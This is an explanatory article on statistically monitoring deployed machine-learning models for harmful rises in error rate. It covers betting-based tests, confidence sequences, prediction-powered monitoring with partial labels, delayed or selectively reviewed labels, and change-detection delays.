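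With a bet of 2.1, wealth grows in the long run only if the error rate exceeds about 9.2%. Between 5% and 9.2%, the null is false, but the gambler stakes too much to profit, so the alarm may never sound. A poor bet doesn't weaken the false alarm guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on how good the bets are.

One remedy, which statisticians call the method of mixtures, is to split the initial wealth among several bets. A gambler could put a third on each of the bets 0.63, 2.1 and 5.3 and run the three games separately. The total is still a wealth process, because an average of fair games is fair, and it is always at least a third of what the best of the three bets alone would have produced. At a true rate of 15%, this delays the alarm by at most about 16 items in this rough calculation, compared with putting everything on the best of the three.

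The other remedy is to learn the bet from the data. Timans and colleagues use a formula from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas:

λ_t = (m − c) / (v + (m − c)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses before case t. They set the bet to zero if the formula gives a negative number and cap it at 1/(2c), so that no single case can cost more than half the wealth. The formula is an approximation, and for rare errors it is cautious. At a true rate of 15% and a ceiling of 5%, it settles at 0.73 instead of 2.1, which raises the rough waiting time from 43 items to 63. It also needs some data before its estimates become useful.

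### From tests to confidence sequences

A test against a single ceiling checks only whether the risk exceeds that ceiling, but a user may also want to know how high the risk is. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate this by playing many games at once, one for every possible mean m between 0 and 1. Each game starts with a wealth of 1 and uses m in place of the ceiling. At any time, the data have not ruled out the values of m whose wealth has stayed below 1/δ, and the smallest of these values is a lower bound on the true mean. The bound is too high only if wealth has reached 1/δ in the game where m equals the true mean, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most δ. With suitable bets, the wealth falls as m rises, so a search over a fine grid of m values is enough and there is no need to play infinitely many games.

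Suppose 15 of the first 100 cases are errors and the gambler aimed every bet at an error rate of 15%. The lower bound is about 7.7%, because the wealth is at least 20 in every game with m up to that value. An ordinary 95% lower bound, valid for a single check at 100 cases, would be 9.1%. The test and the bound are the same procedure, because the wealth in the game for c reaches 1/δ exactly when the lower bound passes c.

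Such a series of bounds is a confidence sequence, an idea that goes back to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967. Howard and colleagues define it by the requirement

P(for all t ≥ 1, the true value at time t lies within the bounds at time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval satisfies the weaker condition that, for each t separately, the true value lies within the bounds with probability 1 − δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as whether "for all t" is inside or outside the probability statement. Howard and colleagues also show that the stronger condition, with "for all t" inside, makes the guarantee hold at any time, including one picked in hindsight because the bounds looked most alarming then.

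This protection makes the bounds wider. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. In one of Howard and colleagues' constructions, a two-sided 95% bound lies about 3.0 standard errors from the average at the sample size for which the user has tuned it, and 3.6 at a hundred times that size. They find that a good confidence sequence can stay within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

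### Hoeffding, betting and empirical-Bernstein bounds

Methods for building these bounds differ in how much information they use from the data. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) shows that many classical inequalities, including those of Hoeffding and Bernstein, have versions that hold at all times at once. In the Hoeffding version, each case multiplies the wealth by exp(λ(z − m) − λ²/8). The term λ²/8 allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. The bound is close to the best available when the error rate is 50%, because the losses then have exactly this variance. At an error rate of 1%, the variance is only 0.0099, and the bound is about five times as wide as necessary.

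Empirical-Bernstein bounds replace the worst-case variance with an estimate from the data. Howard and colleagues compared several bounds in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 observations each. At an error rate of 1%, the Hoeffding bound was far too wide, while the empirical-Bernstein bound was nearly as narrow as one designed for such data. A shortcut that inserts the estimated variance into a formula for normal data gave slightly narrower intervals but too many false alarms.

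Betting bounds also adapt to the variance of the losses, and to their skew. The betting game is exactly fair when m equals the true mean, whereas the Hoeffding and Bernstein games are slightly worse than fair and so accumulate evidence more slowly. Grünwald (2023), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudy-Smith and Ramdas*, judged that the new bounds beat the best earlier ones, "sometimes by vast margin", even for samples of fixed size. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations of a single sharp shift, the test with betting bounds had the most power.

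### Why a drifting mean rules out most of these bounds

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's confidence sequences assume that the mean, given the past, is the same at every step. A deployed model's risk may drift, leaving no single mean to estimate. The natural target is then the running risk, the average of the risks so far. But a test that adapts its bets to past data can exceed its allowed false alarm rate even if the running risk never exceeds the limit.

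Suppose the limit is 10%, and the risk is 2% for the first 200 cases and 18% for the next 200. The running risk rises to exactly 10% at case 400 and never exceeds it. A gambler who bets nothing on the first 200 cases and 0.89 on each of the rest will typically finish with a wealth of about 360. A rule that sets its bets according to recent errors would behave similarly. This wealth is misleading evidence about the running risk because the gambler has in effect given all the weight to the bad period.

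The same alarm would be correct for a user who tracks the current risk, as Timans and colleagues do, because 18% is above the limit. Their test therefore still works under drift.

For the running risk, every case has to count equally. The conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound of Howard and colleagues achieves this by keeping λ constant within each game. Let R_i be the risk at step i, and let ẑ_i be a prediction of the loss z_i from earlier losses, for instance their mean. For each λ between 0 and 1, the process

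exp(λ Σ(z_i − R_i) − ψ(λ) Σ(z_i − ẑ_i)²), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ,

is a wealth process however the risks R_i change. The first sum measures how far the observed losses exceed their expected total, and the second estimates the variance. Averaging over many values of λ gives another wealth process, and the phrase "conjugate mixture" refers to a choice of weights for which this average has an explicit formula. Ville's inequality then limits how large the first sum can ever become. Dividing that limit by t and subtracting it from the average loss gives a lower bound on the running risk.

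Podkopaev and Ramdas call this the only valid choice for drifting data among the bounds they compare. However, betting causes difficulty only when the bets change. A gambler who bet 0.89 on all 400 cases in the example would have lost almost everything before the bad period began. In general, if the bet is constant, the inequality 1 + x ≤ eˣ shows that the gambler's expected net gain is at most zero as long as the running risk stays within the limit. A mixture of constant bets would therefore also be valid under drift.

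The empirical-Bernstein bound loses little tightness in exchange for this robustness. When Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two bounds on data without drift, the betting bound was tighter only for small samples. Howard and colleagues also give a closed-form version that is easier to compute but looser. At an error rate of 15% and 10,000 cases, it puts the 95% bounds about 1.7 percentage points from the average, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary interval. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the mixture version for monitoring with few labels.

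A common way to tighten the bounds is to keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound seen so far. This works if the mean is constant, because all the bounds then refer to the same number. Howard and colleagues warn that if the mean drifts, these combined bounds may eventually exclude every value. In that case, it is more sensible to use the bounds for the present time.

A third option for drifting data is the asymptotic confidence sequence, which extends the normal approximation to continuous checking. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops a version that tracks a running average of changing means. Its error guarantee is only approximate and improves as the sample grows. This is a drawback when monitoring starts with few labels and the errors are rare, because the normal approximation is least accurate under those conditions.

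### What the guarantee depends on

The proof for the betting test needs only that losses are never negative. Losses also need an upper limit when the user wants to bound a risk from above, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do for the source risk before comparing it with the risk in deployment. Without that limit, a very rare but enormous loss could dominate the true mean and be absent from the sample. Methods for heavy-tailed losses replace the limit with another assumption, such as a known limit on the variance of the loss.

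The betting proof requires only that the expected loss on the next case is at most c, whatever has happened so far, so the cases need not be independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe an adversary who sees the gambler's bets and then picks the distribution of the next observation. The guarantee holds even then, provided the adversary keeps the mean at the stated value.

Duplicated cases violate the condition. Suppose a hospital's software enters every patient five times. If the model errs on a patient's first entry, it is certain to err on the next four, so the expected loss on those entries is far above 5% even if the model errs on only 5% of patients. Counting each case five times raises the wealth to the fifth power, so the alarm sounds when the correctly counted wealth reaches 20^(1/5), or about 1.8. Ville's inequality then guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 1/1.8,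 about 55%. Repeated visits by the same patient can cause a weaker form of the same problem.

The labelled cases need to be representative of the model's outputs, because the test only tracks risk on the cases whose losses enter it. If staff label mainly the outputs that someone has complained about, the wealth can grow quickly even though the model's overall risk is unchanged.

The false alarm rate δ applies to a single wealth process that the user never restarts. If ten monitors each have a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can be as high as 50%. Computing the wealth from only the most recent cases also makes false alarms more likely, because each new window is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. Timans and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but use such windows to react faster to changes. Choosing the next bet based on recent cases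 is safe as long as the wealth itself carries over from the beginning.

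## Tracking risk with full or partial labels

The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose compares two numbers. One is U_S, an upper bound on the source risk. Developers compute it once, before release, from labelled cases they held back from training. The other is L_t, a lower bound on the risk in deployment, which the monitor recomputes as labelled cases arrive. The test raises an alarm at the first time t when

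L_t > U_S + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. For a relative tolerance, the right-hand side becomes (1 + ε)U_S, and for a fixed ceiling it is simply the ceiling. The model can be a black box, since the test uses only its losses.

L_t comes from one of the confidence sequences described above. For U_S, an ordinary bound for a single check is enough.

### Why the two error probabilities add up

Let δ_S be the probability that U_S is lower than the true source risk, and δ_T the probability that L_t is ever higher than the true risk in deployment. Suppose that no harmful shift has occurred, so R_T ≤ R_S + ε. If both bounds are correct, then at every t

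L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U_S + ε,

and the test stays silent. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound, and the probability of that is at most δ_S + δ_T. The two errors need not be independent. The same argument works for drifting data if the running risk replaces R_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each bound half of the permitted false alarm rate. With a fixed ceiling there is no source bound, and L_t can have all of it.

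An error in U_S lasts as long as the monitor runs. If the held-back cases were unusually easy and U_S is two points too low, a five-point tolerance is effectively a three-point tolerance. Ten hospitals that rely on the same U_S would all have the same error.

Even a correct U_S makes the test less sensitive. In the example with overlapping clusters, where the source risk is 12.7%, 1,000 source cases put U_S about 2.5 points above the estimated risk. With a tolerance of five points, L_t has to exceed about 20.2% on average, although a shift becomes harmful at 17.7%. Shifts that bring the share of class 1 to between 44% and 53% therefore count as harmful, but the test will usually miss them however long it runs. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of source cases, so halving it takes about 4,000 cases.

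### The first experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tried the test on that example. They shifted the share of class 1 to each of 20 values between 10% and 90%, drew up to 2,000 shifted cases in batches of 50, and repeated the procedure 250 times. They again used a tolerance of five points and a source sample of 1,000 cases. The tests with tighter bounds, which had more power, also raised alarms after fewer cases. In the drifting version described earlier, the test on the running risk consistently raised an alarm.

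Another experiment tested a covariate shift. The task was to separate two equal groups of points, one around the centre of a circle and the other around its edge. The source data covered only a third of the edge, so a straight line separated the groups well. In deployment, points appeared all the way round the edge, and no straight line could separate the groups well. With only 100 source cases for U_S and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the test needed few deployment cases to detect the rise in risk.

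Conformal test martingales did much worse on the label shifts, even though Podkopaev and Ramdas gave them a score that uses the true labels. When the share of class 1 was 75% from the first deployment case, the martingales never grew because the data were stable. Starting with 100 source cases helped, but many of the 50 runs still missed the shift. Slow benign and slow harmful drifts produced similar curves. These methods detect change within the stream, so they can miss a model that is bad from its first day in a new hospital.

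To test real images, the researchers trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and ran it on corrupted ones from the MNIST-C collection, with a tolerance of ten points and 50 runs per setting. Translation, which moves the digit within the frame, consistently caused an alarm, while blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not, even though translation is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. Five newly trained networks all had the same weakness.

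The last experiment monitored a classifier that outputs a set of candidate labels. The loss was 1 if the set left out the correct label, and the researchers tuned the sets to do so on at most 10% of clean photographs. They then tested images from CIFAR-10-C with three levels of fog, using a tolerance of five percentage points. Only the heaviest fog consistently harmed coverage, the share of sets containing the correct label. Larger sets, tuned to miss the correct label at most 5% of the time, made fog less harmful, but the heaviest level still led to alarms.

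These results support the central claim that a test on the loss can separate harmful shifts from visible but harmless ones. But the corruptions are artificial, and in every experiment the monitor had the true label of each case, which few deployed models have.

The simplest way to reduce the experts' work is to have them label a random fraction of cases and run the same test on those. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but alarms take longer. If an alarm needs 43 labelled cases and experts label one case in 16, the model handles almost 700 cases before the alarm.

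### Adding predicted labels

Zhang and colleagues try to recover some of that time by also using the other 15 cases. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, predicts the missing labels with either a larger model or the deployed model itself. It uses the few true labels to correct for errors in those predictions.

At each step there are n labelled cases and N unlabelled ones. Let z be the loss of an output scored against the true label, and z̃ its loss scored against the predicted label. The estimate of the risk at that step is

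R̂ = η × (average z̃ over the N unlabelled cases) + (average of z − η z̃ over the n labelled cases).

The weight η ≥ 0 sets how much the estimate relies on predictions. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the true labels. The monitor averages these estimates over time, puts the empirical-Bernstein bound for drifting data around the average, and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule.

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 20 of every 100 answers, and the predictor marks half of all answers as wrong at random. Averaging its predictions would give an error rate of 50%. With η = 1, the unlabelled cases contribute 0.50 on average. On the labelled cases, the true loss averages 0.20 and the predicted loss averages 0.50, so the difference contributes −0.30. The sum is the correct risk, 0.20. The cancellation works for any predictor and any η, because z̃ has the same expected value among labelled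 and unlabelled cases when both come from the same distribution.

However, η must depend only on data from earlier steps. A user who picked it after seeing the current data could choose whichever value made the risk look highest.

Being right on average doesn't make the estimate precise. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, the estimate based on the useless predictor has a variance of 0.427, against 0.160 for the true label alone. Now take a better predictor, which catches 18 of the 20 wrong answers and wrongly marks 4 of the 80 right ones. The estimate is again correct on average (0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20), and its variance falls to 0.071. The general formula is

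Var(R̂) = σ²/n − 2ηγ/n + η²s²(1/n + 1/N),

where σ² is the variance of the true loss, s² that of the predicted loss and γ their covariance. The variance is smallest at

η* = γ / ((1 + n/N) s²),

where it equals (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)), with ρ the correlation between true and predicted loss. For the useless predictor, ρ and η* are both zero, and the best estimate ignores the predictions. For the better one, η* is 0.74 and the variance is 0.059, or 37% of the variance with the label alone. A perfect predictor would cut the variance to a sixteenth, exactly as if all 16 cases had true labels.

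Nobody knows γ and s² in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from the previous 60 steps. Shorter windows worked better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the guide to a Python library that implements the method, suggests pooling all earlier batches instead. Both choices keep the false alarm guarantee because they use only past data.

### How much the predictions help

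Zhang and colleagues' main experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In the first, an image classifier received photographs that gradually became noisier, and a much deeper network supplied the predicted labels. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor that used predictions raised its alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used labels alone did so at about step 800. The alarms came at about steps 760 and 790 when the loss was the squared error of the classifier's probabilities and the classifier supplied its own predicted labels.

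The second experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from five benchmarks. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, which a larger model had also failed. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm was raised at about step 500 with predictions and about step 530 without them. Results were similar for a medical language model that began to receive questions from outside medicine, and for a simulated radio receiver.

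The delay, measured from when the running risk crossed the limit, fell from 200 steps to 160 on images and from 250 to 220 on questions. At one label per step, that saves 40 and 30 labels. The image monitor used about 11,400 predicted labels to save 40 true ones. The gain is modest, but it can be worthwhile if a specialist has to supply each true label and predictions are nearly free.

A better predictor increases it. The table gives the average step at which the question-answering monitor raised its alarm. With labels alone, the average was about step 530.

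| Predictor | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with adaptive η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 as the predictor and an adaptive weight, the delay after the crossing is about 170 steps, a third less than with labels alone. Adapting the weight helps most when the predictor is weak. On images, a fixed weight with an inaccurate predictor could be slower than labels alone, while an adaptive weight did about as well as labels alone. Predictors stronger than GPT-4.1 would presumably shorten the delay further. But GPT-4.1 is already far stronger than the 2-billion-parameter model it was checking. A company that deploys its best model has no stronger model to use as a predictor, and a predictor that makes the same mistakes as the deployed model will tend to mark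 them as correct.

Part of the gain in variance also gets lost on the way to the alarm. The empirical-Bernstein bound requires values between 0 and 1, but a prediction-powered estimate can lie anywhere from −η to 1 + η. The monitor has to compress this range by a factor of 1 + 2η, and the gap between the risk and the limit shrinks with it. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate delay for a shift that is present from the start:

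delay ≈ ln(1/δ_T) / (λΔ/(1 + 2η) − ψ(λ)v/(1 + 2η)²).

Here Δ is the gap between the risk and the limit, v is the variance of the estimate, and λ and ψ are the same as in the empirical-Bernstein bound. For the better predictor from the example, with η = 1, a gap of five points and the best λ for each method, the formula gives a delay of 248 steps with labels alone and 209 with predictions. Predictions reduce the variance by 56% but the delay by only 16%; without the compression, the delay would be 133 steps. For a gap of one point, they cut the delay by nearly half, from about 5,400 steps to 2,900. By this calculation, predictions help most with small rises in risk, where the labels-only test is slowest. The experiment with questions that the model could not answer was a less favourable case.

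All these alarm times depend on a lax error budget. Zhang and colleagues allow a total false alarm rate of 25%, with 20% for the deployment bound (δ_T) and 5% for the source bound, so up to one monitor in four could raise a false alarm on a healthy model. The actual rate can be lower. In a separate check on question answering with δ_T at 15%, the share of false alarms stayed below that level throughout. But a user who wants a stricter guarantee would have to wait longer for alarms. If the total were 5%, split in the same proportion, δ_T would be 4%. Since ln(1/0.04) is twice ln(1/0.2), the approximate delay would double for both methods. The source bound would also be wider. The comparison between the two monitors is therefore fair, but a cautious user should expect longer delays than those reported.

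A tutorial for the same library, GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, is laxer still. It simulates a customer-service assistant that hallucinates, or invents facts, in 28% of conversations. The threshold and the permitted false alarm rate are both 30%. Each week a language model acting as a judge scores 100 conversations, and people review 20 of them, chosen at random. When the hallucination rate stayed constant, the prediction-powered monitor raised no alarm in 50 weeks. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. It passed 30% in week 18, and its running average did so in week 25, but the monitor raised no alarm until week 38, when the assistant was hallucinating in about 55% of conversations.

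Much of that delay comes from tracking the running risk, which still included 15 good weeks. GLIDE recommends averaging over recent batches to regain sensitivity, but this brings back the extra false alarms of moving windows.

### Labels that arrive late

Delayed labels don't invalidate the test if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, but the monitor's estimate then describes earlier patients. If a mortality label takes two weeks and a ward admits 40 patients a day, the model will have assessed 560 more patients before the first complete label from after a shift arrives. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe this effect as a lag in the estimate, not a bias.

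Delayed labels can cause a false alarm when the delay depends on the label. If the label is whether a patient survives for two weeks, a death on the third day is known that day, but survival is known only after two weeks. Suppose that 5% of patients die, and that the model is wrong about 60% of those who die and 2% of those who survive. Its overall error rate is 4.9%. A monitor that uses each label as soon as it arrives will receive only deaths for its first two weeks, and will measure an error rate of around 60%. With the ceiling of 5% and the bet of 2.1 used earlier, three errors among the first five deaths would be enough to trigger an alarm. Processing patients in order of admission, each two weeks after admission even if they died sooner, avoids this problem.

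Prati and de Faria avoid waiting for labels by substituting the deployed model's class probabilities until the true labels arrive. They first calibrate these probabilities so that, say, cases given a 70% chance of belonging to a class do belong to it about 70% of the time. The resulting risk estimate is unbiased if the calibration is right and if, among cases with the same model scores, the missing labels are distributed like the observed ones. When one class is confirmed sooner than another, the calibration is fitted to a distorted sample and the correction is only partial. A concept shift would also make the calibration inaccurate until enough new labels had arrived, so the probabilities are least reliable when monitoring is most needed. The method seems better suited to a dashboard than to an alarm with a guaranteed error rate.

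Labels may also arrive in bursts. When only every k-th step has labels, Zhang and colleagues fill the steps in between with a bound computed from unlabelled data. This still performed better on images than using labels alone, but the method, otherwise free of assumptions, then needs one about the errors of the proxy, a quantity computed without labels that stands in for the loss.

### Labels only for flagged cases

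Many organisations already have a stream of labels because staff review whatever looks suspicious, but these labels are unsuitable for estimating risk. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and a filter flags 200 of them for review. Of the flagged answers, 80 are harmful, as are 98 of the 9,800 that nobody reads. The true rate of harmful answers is 1.78%, but the rate among reviewed answers is 40%.

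A monitor can't reliably allow for this by comparing the 40% with its past value. If someone makes the filter stricter, so that it flags only 100 answers, of which 60 are harmful, the reviewed rate jumps to 60% and the monitor would raise a false alarm, although the assistant hasn't changed. And if the harmful share of unflagged answers rises from 1% to 5%, the true rate more than triples to 5.7%, but the monitor would miss the change because the reviewed rate stays at 40%.

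Selection is inherent in lending, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Prati and de Faria contrast this kind of selection, where the model's decisions determine which labels exist, with random audits, which give an unbiased estimate from fewer cases.

Predicted labels don't solve the problem, because the prediction-powered correction assumes that the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose a judge marks 50% of the flagged answers as harmful, ten points too many, and 0.5% of the unflagged ones, half a point too few. Its average over all answers is about 1.5%. If the only true labels come from flagged answers, the assumption fails, and the correction subtracts ten points from the overall average, giving an estimated harm rate of about −8.5%.

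The monitor can estimate the true risk from partial labels if every case has some chance of review and staff record that chance. If π is the probability that a case gets a label, the monitor multiplies the loss of each labelled case by 1/π and counts unlabelled cases as zero. On average the result equals the true risk, because a case with a 1% chance of review counts 100 times when it is reviewed. In the example, staff could keep reviewing all 200 flagged answers and add a random 1% of the rest, which is 98 more. They would expect to find 80 harmful answers in the first group and an average of 0.98 in the second. Each harmful answer in the second group counts as 100, so the estimate averages 80 + 98 = 178 harmful answers in 10,000, which is the true number.

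The estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, whereas a simple random sample of the same size, 298 answers, would have a standard error of about 0.75 points. Reviewing every flagged answer is a sensible way to catch individual incidents, but it wastes labels when the goal is to measure the overall rate.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines this weighting with predictions. Its estimate is the average proxy score F over all cases plus the average of (A/π)(Y − F), where Y is the audited outcome and A is 1 if the case was audited and 0 otherwise. The paper puts an anytime-valid confidence sequence around this estimate. In the example, the formula would correct the judge's −8.5%, because the few audits of unflagged answers would be weighted to represent all unflagged answers.

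A user who controls π can also collect labels for the cases where they are most informative. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) derives rules for choosing which cases to label so that a prediction-powered estimate has lower variance and stays unbiased. Its confidence intervals reached their intended accuracy with substantially fewer labels than existing methods needed. These intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so on their own they don't justify continuous checking. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides one budget between true labels and several predictors of different cost.

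Weighting cannot help with cases that had no chance of review, and it is unreliable when the chances are unknown. In hospitals, doctors decide which patients to test, often for reasons that never enter the record. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates several forms of such selection, including some where the label itself affects whether it is observed. The probability of observing each patient is known in the simulation but, as the paper notes, has to be estimated in practice.

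### Letting the inputs decide when to label

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies a monitor that uses input shifts to decide when to collect labels, but bases its alarm only on the labels. The monitor compares the average inputs in each block of cases with the source data. If a block looks shifted, it requests a label for every case in the next block.

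The monitor decides what to label before it sees the cases, so it can't pick out the bad ones, and the betting test remains valid. This holds for a limit on the current risk, which is what Cao tests. The scheme would fail for a limit on the running risk because it gives extra weight to the periods it chooses to label, much like the gambler who bet only on the bad half of the data.

Cao tried the monitor on a model trained on Californian census survey data to predict income. The data shifted by similar amounts in the District of Columbia and South Dakota, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in the District of Columbia and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. When the budget allowed labels for 1% of cases under source conditions, the input-triggered monitor detected three harmful shifts after roughly 1,100 to 2,000 cases on average. The best of three designs that used only past labels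 to decide when to label took about three and a half times as long. With a budget of 0.2%, the best of these designs took at least twelve times as long as the input-triggered monitor.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the 1% budget applies only while the data resemble the source. In the District of Columbia, the monitor requested labels for more than 99% of cases because the inputs kept looking shifted, even though the model had improved. Second, the input trigger can miss harm that doesn't come from a change in the inputs. When Cao changed the losses but not the inputs, as in a concept shift, the trigger missed the harm within 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs. A hybrid that gives half of the budget to a schedule based on past labels detected the harm in all 500 runs. It took about 9,600 cases on average, roughly twice as many as the label-based schedule needed with the whole budget.

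## Detection delay and what the absence of an alarm shows

The tests described so far limit how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not how long it can take to detect that a model has passed its threshold. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee, since its false alarm rate would be zero. Working monitors can also be slow to raise an alarm. The customer-service monitor described earlier raised no alarm for 20 weeks after the assistant's hallucination rate passed the threshold.

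### From "no alarm" to "acceptable risk"

Someone who treats silence as evidence of safety relies on an argument like this:

1. The monitor has raised no alarm on a representative set of labelled cases.
2. If the risk had been above the limit, the monitor would very probably have raised an alarm by now.
3. Therefore the risk has probably been within the limit.
4. Future cases will resemble past ones.
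5. Therefore the risk will probably remain within the limit.

Users can ensure that the first premise holds by labelling cases at random. The second premise is that the test has enough power, meaning that it would probably raise an alarm if the risk were unacceptable. The false alarm guarantee doesn't establish this, because it only limits the chance of an alarm when the risk is acceptable. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has become harmful, and its monitor has a false alarm rate of 5%. The absence of an alarm would lower that chance to only about 16% if the monitor's power is 30%, but to about 1% if its power is 95%.

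Power depends on how far the risk has risen and how many labelled cases have arrived since. The usual measure of this is the detection delay, the number of observations between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm. Not all published delays are counted from the start of the shift. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, start counting only when the running risk crosses the limit.

Timans and colleagues prove that if the risk is above the ceiling at all but finitely many steps, their betting test will eventually raise an alarm with probability 1. This result, called consistency, puts no limit on how long the alarm can take. The proof also assumes that the bets are small. If the bet is constant and too large, the alarm may never come, as shown earlier.

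### How a good history hides a bad present

Suppose an assistant has handled 10,000 interactions with a risk of 1%, so about 100 went wrong. Its risk then jumps to 10%, and the limit is 3%. After n further interactions, the running risk is

(100 + 0.1n) / (10,000 + n),

which exceeds 3% only when n is greater than 200/0.07, or about 2,860. By then the assistant has made some 286 more errors, although its current risk has been more than three times the limit since the jump. This is the delay for someone who knows the risks exactly. A lower confidence bound has to clear the limit as well, and a margin of three standard errors brings the total to roughly 3,800.

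The delay is proportional to the length of the good history. After a million interactions at 1% risk, the running risk would take about 286,000 more interactions to cross the limit. A monitor of the running risk therefore becomes less sensitive the longer a model behaves well, which is also when its users are most likely to trust it.

Testing the current risk removes this problem from the hypothesis, because an interaction with a 10% risk violates a 3% limit whatever came before it. But the problem can return through the bets. A gambler with a constant bet loses wealth throughout the good period and has to win it back. For a single sharp shift, Timans and colleagues derive an approximate worst-case delay of order

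(ln(1/δ) + T) / (λμ),

where T is the time of the shift, λ the bet and μ the amount by which the new risk exceeds the ceiling. In the example, a small constant bet costs about 0.02λ of log wealth per interaction before the jump and earns 0.07λ after it. Making up the loss takes 200λ/0.07λ, or about 2,860 interactions, exactly as with the running risk. A larger constant bet can be worse. The bet of 2.4, which is the best one against a risk of 10%, would leave the gambler so poor that the alarm took about 11,800 interactions.

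Timans and colleagues avoid most of this loss by betting nothing while the average loss is below the ceiling. But if that average covers all past interactions, betting starts only after the same 2,860 interactions, and the alarm comes after roughly 3,600. If it covers only the last 200, betting starts after about 45 interactions and the alarm comes after about 180.

### Results for the current risk

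Timans and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, setting both the ceiling and the permitted false alarm rate at 10%. In the first, a classifier trained on photographs of objects had to flag images of house numbers as outliers. The share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps, and each missed outlier or needless flag counted as a loss of 1.

The other two tasks used naturally occurring shifts. A classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 received images from the following five years, in which land use had changed. A second model predicted the condition of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. Both models produced a set or range of answers, and the loss was 1 if the set or range left out the correct answer.

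The researchers monitored many settings of each model at once and averaged the delays. The table gives the results with one labelled case per step. The simple rule raised an alarm whenever the average loss over the last 50 cases exceeded the ceiling. The last column shows the share of settings for which this rule raised false alarms too often.

| Task | Betting test, all past cases | Betting test, last 50 cases | Simple rule, last 50 cases | Settings with too many false alarms under the simple rule |
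|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 563 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | 262 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Gas turbine | 1,416 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these experiments, although it was allowed a 10% false alarm rate. This conservatism partly explains its delays. Forgetting old cases helped most on the turbine, whose long healthy period resembles the good history in the example. Shortening the window further, to ten cases, made the betting test slower on outliers (394 steps) because bets based on so few cases mostly follow noise. The delays also varied greatly, and on satellite images their standard deviation was larger than their average.

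### Restarting the test

A more direct remedy is to start a new test. A monitor that began at the moment of the jump would need only about 57 interactions to raise an alarm, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Since nobody knows when a jump will come, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method, due to Gary Lorden, that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects its null hypothesis.

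Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn this into a general method. Their Shiryaev–Roberts detector gives the gambler one new dollar before each case and adds it to the money already in play. If L_n is the factor by which case n multiplies a bet, the total is

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), with M₀ = 0.

A second version, named after the classical CUSUM procedure, keeps only the most successful game: M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1). The detector raises an alarm when M_n reaches a threshold A. In both versions, a long good period does little to delay a later alarm, because new games keep starting with fresh money. Shin and colleagues recommend the first version, which never raises the alarm later than the second at the same threshold.

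Their guarantee is that the average run length, the expected number of cases before the first alarm if no harmful shift ever occurs, is at least A. While the null is true, the games are at best fair, so the gambler's expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of dollars put in. The total is at least A when the alarm sounds, so the expected number of dollars, and hence of cases, is also at least A. The proof doesn't require independent cases or a known distribution.

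Shin and colleagues applied a detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and the threshold was 1,000, which is more than ten regular seasons of games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

In the example with the assistant, a threshold of 10,000 gives a delay of about ln(10,000)/0.053 = 174 interactions, where 0.053 is the growth of log wealth per interaction under the best bet. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that no detector can improve on this formula in the worst case as the required run length grows. They also construct a detector that matches it for bounded losses without knowing the new risk in advance.

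### Detecting a change without a fixed limit

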